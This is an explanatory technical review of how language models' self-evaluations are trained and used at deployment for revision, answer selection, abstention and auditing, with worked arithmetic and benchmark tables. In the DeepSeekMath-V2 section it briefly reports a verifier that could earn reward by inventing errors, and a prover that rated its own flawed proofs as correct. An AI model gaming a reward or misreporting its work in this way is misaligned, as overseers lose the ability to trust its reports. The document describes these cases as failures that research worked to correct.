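Yang and colleagues tested replacing the verifier with the model's own prediction of the verifier's score. They took the Open-Reasoner-Zero model after 200 steps of training and then rewarded its answers only with its predicted score, while still using the verifier to train that prediction. Training collapsed after about 60 more steps. The predicted score was accurate enough to be useful as a tenth of the advantage, but not as the only reward.

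## Using the evaluation after deployment to select, abstain or revise

A developer who has trained a model to evaluate its answers can keep the evaluation in the deployed system. Running it takes extra computation on every query, but it can improve what users see even if training on evaluations has not improved the answers themselves.

### How a critique changes the answer

In *self-critique*, a model writes an answer y₀ to a question x, criticises it in a text c, and then writes a revised answer y₁ after reading both. The probability that the user gets a certain revised answer is

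$$p(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\, c} p(y_0 \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y_0)\; p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)$$

Unlike a dropped evaluation, the critique can't be left out, because the last factor depends on it.

Revising rejected answers improves accuracy only if the revisions are right more often than the answers they replace. Consider again the model that answers 17 × 24 correctly 80 percent of the time. It approves 408 in 72 percent of all cases and 398 in 12 percent, and it rejects each of them in 8 percent. Suppose the system revises only rejected answers, and a revision is right with probability q. The user then gets the right answer with probability 0.72 + 0.16q. This is more than 0.80 only if q is above one half, because half of the rejected answers were already right. Replacing each rejected answer with a new sample gives q = 0.8 and a total of 84.8 percent, so revising from a critique is worthwhile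 only if the revisions are right more than 80 percent of the time.

*Self-Refine* (2023) used one model, without further training, and gave it separate prompts for the first draft, the feedback and the revision. The model repeated the feedback and revision steps until it met a stopping condition. In one example it made a reply about table tennis more engaging, and in another it made a program more efficient.

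Reasoning problems proved harder. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback on their first answers, and that their accuracy sometimes fell. In the example, this could happen if the model rejected answers at random. 80 percent of the rejected answers would then be right, so revising them would lower accuracy if fewer than 80 percent of the revisions were right.

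### Proofs that the model checks and rewrites

Developers have since trained models to criticise and revise. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to compare with a reference. They first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatal errors). The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the errors. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the errors the verifier reported were real. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96.

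The model that writes the proofs also has to analyse them. Without training for this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore covers both tasks:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its analysis. An output in the wrong format earns nothing. With m = 1, the rewards are:

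| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Unlike in Post-Completion Learning, a complete proof always earns more than a flawed one. The model also gains nothing by giving up on hard problems. If a proof is complete with probability p and otherwise worthless, a model that always predicts failure earns an expected reward of 0.24 + 0.52p, which still rises with p.

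At inference, the model gets its previous proof and analysis and tries to fix the errors. It stops when it gives its proof full marks or has made eight attempts. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Proof scores rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. When the model worked on each problem 32 times, the proofs it rated highest were much better than average. The scores came from the final version of the verifier used to train the model, so part of the improvement may be specific to that verifier.

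A larger search begins with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each. In every round, the system keeps the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that identify errors, and writes one revision for each proof-analysis pair. It stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems of IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

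The search takes a lot of computation. If every revision also gets 64 analyses, one round produces 512 proofs and 32,768 analyses. The experiments include no run that used the same amount of computation only to generate proofs, so we can't tell how much of the success comes from the evaluations.

### Training the critic with the solution in view

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, measured the effect of the critic more directly. Their method builds on the observation that a model finds errors more easily when it can see a correct solution. A copy of the model sees the reference solution and criticises an answer, and the verifier learns to produce the same criticism without the reference. The verifier also earns a reward for correct verdicts.

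In use, Qwen3-8B answers a question and the verifier accepts the answer or rejects it with feedback. The model revises until the verifier accepts or 20 rounds have passed. The test used questions that Qwen3-8B rarely or never answered correctly by itself:

| Science questions | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved in preliminary attempts | 1.5 | 2.1 | 21.0 |
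| Solved in under 20 percent of attempts | 11.5 | 11.4 | 42.4 |

The untrained verifier made almost no difference, much as Huang and colleagues found in 2023. Training helped less in mathematics. On problems the model rarely solved, accuracy was 20.6 percent with an untrained verifier and 27.4 percent with a trained one.

Part of the benefit comes from the written feedback rather than the verdict. Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones and varied only the feedback. On the rarely solved mathematics problems, feedback from the untrained model raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only telling the model that its solution seemed incorrect. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

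They also used the loop to train the model that writes the answers, rewarding it when its final answer was right. This raised the accuracy of its first answers, with no verifier at test time, from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on the rarely solved problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on those it had never solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same extra computation brought no gain. Most of the improvement remained when the model criticised itself during training instead of using the trained verifier. Its average first-answer accuracy on the two sets rose from 23.7 to 29.8 percent, compared with 31.2 percent with the trained verifier.

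This training rewarded right answers, not good criticism, so the gain probably comes from practice at revising. Song and colleagues also trained a model on a second attempt after feedback, but in most of their tests its first answers were only about as good as those of a model trained on a single attempt.

The model trained to predict critiques was also used to criticise and revise its own answers for up to five rounds. Accuracy levelled off after a few rounds. Rewarding the model for critiques that led to better second answers made little difference in mathematics. Adding the loss for predicting an outside critic's feedback made the improvement larger but did not make it continue for more rounds. By contrast, Wu and Raghunathan's trained verifier brought further gains over 20 rounds.

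### Choosing among several answers

Selection chooses which of several answers the user sees, without changing their text. In a safety experiment in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model learned to continue web text and to copy a judge's verdicts on whether its continuations were safe. At inference, the model wrote eight continuations and eight verdicts on each, and the system showed the continuation with the best average verdict.

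On five safety benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B rated 98.2 percent of the continuations chosen this way as safe. When the model wrote a single continuation, always taking the most probable next token, 94.6 percent were safe. The fairer baseline is the average of the eight sampled continuations, which was 95.6 percent. Compared with that average, selection reduced the unsafe share from 4.4 to 1.8 percent. Selection by the separate judge that had supplied the training verdicts gave a slightly lower safe share, 97.0 percent. Most of the room for improvement was on the unsafe prompts of one benchmark, XSTest, where the safe share rose from 65.2 to 88.5 percent.

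In mathematics, a system can also choose by *majority voting*, which takes the most common result and needs no evaluation. Suppose the model answers 17 × 24 eight times and evaluates each answer eight times. An answer's score is the share of its evaluations with the verdict "correct".

| Result | Times given | Average score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 408 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
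| 418 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Majority voting picks 398. Choosing the answer with the highest score picks 418, which got lucky with its evaluations. Adding up the scores for each result, or *verdict-weighted voting*, picks 408. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, after training with a reward for correct verdicts, got these results:

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | GPQA-Diamond |
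|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, on average | 52.3 | 82.9 | 24.4 | 20.2 | 34.0 |
| Highest score of eight | 60.9 | 87.2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| Majority voting | 63.1 | 89.4 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 39.1 |
| Verdict-weighted voting | 65.3 | 90.1 | 30.8 | 29.0 | 40.1 |

On MATH500, verdict-weighted voting is 13.0 points more accurate than a single answer, but majority voting alone provides 10.8 of those points. A developer who already samples eight answers loses only 2.2 points on MATH500 by dropping the evaluations, and 0.7 to 2.6 points on the other benchmarks. Choosing the answer with the highest score is less accurate than majority voting on four of the five benchmarks.

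The verdicts also have to be good enough. Before the stage that rewarded correct verdicts, when the model had only learned to imitate a judge, weighting the votes helped on two benchmarks and hurt on three. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* shows the same dependence on training. Chen and colleagues took 32 answers per question from their 1.5-billion-parameter models and added the models' verdicts to the vote. The table shows how accuracy changed:

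| Training | AIME25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Answers only | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Checking only | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

Only the model that had learned to check its answers benefited, and the benefit was small. It solved one more problem out of 30 on AIME25 and six more out of 500 on MATH500.

A more careful rule could use both the number of votes and the verdicts. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a separate model to check solutions and gave each result a the score

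$$r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{N_a M + 1}$$

Here r_a is the average verdict on the result, N is the number of answers, N_a is the number that reached this result, and M is the number of verdicts on each answer. The second term lowers the scores of results the model reached only a few times, because their average verdicts are less reliable. With α = 1, the scores in the example are 0.12 for 398, 0.58 for 408 and 0.41 for 418.

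With this rule, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 contest rose from 54.2 to 70.0 percent using 16 times the computation, and to 83.3 percent using even more computation. The 54.2 percent is the accuracy of a single answer, so voting alone would account for some of the gain.

Damani and colleagues selected answers by voting, with each vote weighted by the model's stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than plain voting, choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence, or weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the answer's text.

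### What selection costs

The median answer of Meta's model on MATH500 is 815 tokens long, and the median evaluation is 84. We can use these lengths to estimate the cost of verdict-weighted voting:

$$8 \times 815 + 64 \times 84 = 6{,}520 + 5{,}376 \approx 11{,}900 \text{ tokens}$$

That is about 15 times the length of one answer. Majority voting uses only the first 6,520 tokens, or eight times the length of one answer. The evaluations therefore add about 80 percent more tokens and raise accuracy by 2.2 points. Those extra tokens could instead generate six or seven more answers, which might also make majority voting more accurate, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

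Writing one evaluation per answer instead of eight would reduce the total to about 7,200 tokens by the same estimate, or nine times the length of one answer, but the scores would be noisier. Evaluations also take up a smaller share of the tokens on harder problems. The median answer on OlympiadBench is more than twice as long as on MATH500, but the evaluations are not longer, so eight answers and 64 evaluations come to about ten times the length of one answer.

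These figures measure generated tokens, not waiting time. A system with enough hardware can generate all eight answers in parallel, then all the evaluations in parallel. But it can't start showing the user an answer until it has chosen one.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can also use the evaluation to decide whether to answer, which requires generating only one answer per question. The Qwen3-4B experiment in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* was designed for this. After solving a problem, the model writes a marker, criticises its solution and states the probability that its result is right.

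The researchers did not need an imitation stage, because the starting model could already follow this format often enough. For 89.1 percent of the problems they tried, at least one of eight outputs had the right form. They sampled and rewarded answers and evaluations separately, with the same balanced pairs as in the last stage of the mathematics experiment. But an evaluation with stated confidence c now earns

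$$R = 1 - (c - r)^2$$

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a *Brier reward*, named after a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. With a confidence of 0.8, the model earns 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. Because the penalty is squared, an honest probability pays best.

The researchers compared this model with the starting model and with one trained only on answers. They prompted those two to judge their solutions in a separate query. All three results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond:

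| Measure | Starting model | Answers only | Answers and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all answers | 65.0 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of answers shown | 67.6 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| Right answers shown, as a share of all | 64.1 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.278 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training only on answers lowered the model's AUROC. In the third and fourth rows, the system shows an answer only if its confidence, averaged over eight evaluations, is at least 0.5. *Selective accuracy* is the accuracy of the answers shown.

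We calculate from the results for each benchmark that, for the model trained on confidence, the threshold withholds about seven of every 100 answers. Nearly six of these are wrong and between one and two are right, so users see about 15 wrong answers instead of 21. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increases selective accuracy by about ten points but loses about five points' worth of right answers.

AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model can score well partly by recognising which questions are hard. This skill helps a system decide when to abstain, but not which of several answers to the same question to choose. Consistent with this, the confidence scores helped less with selection. Choosing the most confident of eight answers gave an average accuracy of 82.0 percent, slightly below the 82.3 percent from majority voting, while confidence-weighted voting reached 82.8 percent.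 Combining selection with abstention worked better. When the system chose the most confident of eight answers and showed it only if its confidence was at least 0.75, selective accuracy was 85.8 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the model trained only on answers.

The model is too confident on hard questions. It gave about 86 percent of its OlympiadBench answers a confidence of at least 0.5, although only 61 percent were right. One might expect the balanced training pairs to have made it too cautious instead, because half of the evaluated answers in training are wrong, whereas 94 percent of the model's answers on GSM8K are right.

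The model also showed some ability to recognise questions that have no answer, even though all its training problems had one. One test problem stated that nine of Haley's trees had died in a typhoon and asked how many more had died than survived, without giving the total number of trees. The model assumed that none had survived and answered 9, which is all the user would have seen without the evaluation. The evaluation included a warning that this assumption was unsupported and a probability of 0.1 for the answer.

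### Separate or joint rewards for confidence

Damani and colleagues used the same squared penalty but rewarded the answer and the confidence jointly, so an underconfident evaluation can reduce the reward for the correct working before it. In Meta's experiment, underconfidence would reduce only the evaluation's reward.

The reported accuracies don't show which design is better, because the models and questions differed and neither design changed accuracy much compared with training on answers alone. The closer comparison by Ma and colleagues favours separate rewards, since a shared reward lowered accuracy. Separate rewards require more generation in training, with up to eight evaluations per problem in addition to the eight answers, whereas the joint method writes each evaluation once, in the same output as its answer.

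A developer can also train a separate model to judge the answers. Damani and colleagues trained such a classifier, which reached an AUROC of 0.78 in mathematics, compared with 0.67 for the model that judged its own answers. But the system then has to run two large models.

### Deciding whether to keep the evaluation

Dropping the evaluation makes sense when a service handles many queries and a mistake does little harm, or when users need to see the answer as the model writes it. It also makes sense when something more reliable can check the result, such as a set of tests for a program. Keeping it makes more sense when wrong answers have serious consequences.

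Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −k. An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, so the system should show it only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for giving an answer is 0.5. If the harm is three times the good, the threshold is 0.75. In Meta's experiment, the threshold of 0.5 withheld about four wrong answers for every right one. Leaving aside the compute used for the evaluations, this would be worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer were more than about a quarter of the good from a right one.

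For abstention, a developer can make the evaluation very short. On HotpotQA, the model of Damani and colleagues used 249 tokens per question with its written analysis and 113 when it stated only a confidence, compared with 92 for the model trained on accuracy alone. Leaving out the analysis increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the gap for the model trained on accuracy alone. The score of Yang and colleagues is even shorter, at one token.

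A developer can also leave out the evaluation when answering users and generate it later for a sample of their questions to audit the model. The answer does not depend on the evaluation, so the system only needs to store the question and answer and let the same model continue from the marker. With the token lengths from MATH500, evaluating one answer in a hundred would increase the number of generated tokens by about 0.1 percent. Audits can also cover more than correctness. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* cites work by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained GPT-5 to follow its answers with "confessions" about where it had failed to comply. They rewarded honesty in the confessions separately from performance on the task.

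The share of answers that the model rejects in an audit is not the share that are wrong. Let s be the fraction of wrong answers it rejects and t the fraction of right answers it rejects. If it rejects a fraction f of all answers, the estimated share of wrong answers is

$$w = \frac{f - t}{s - t}$$

On GSM8K, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model rejected 45.3 percent of its wrong answers and 4.5 percent of its right ones. If it rejected 10 percent of the answers in an audit of similar questions, about (0.10 − 0.045) / (0.453 − 0.045), or 13 percent, of all the audited answers would be wrong. If it rejected 15 percent, the estimate would be 26 percent.

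To measure s and t, the developer needs answers that people or a verifier have already checked, and must measure both again when the model or the kind of question changes. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model's verdicts were no better than chance, so s and t are almost equal and the developer would learn almost nothing from an audit about how many answers are wrong.
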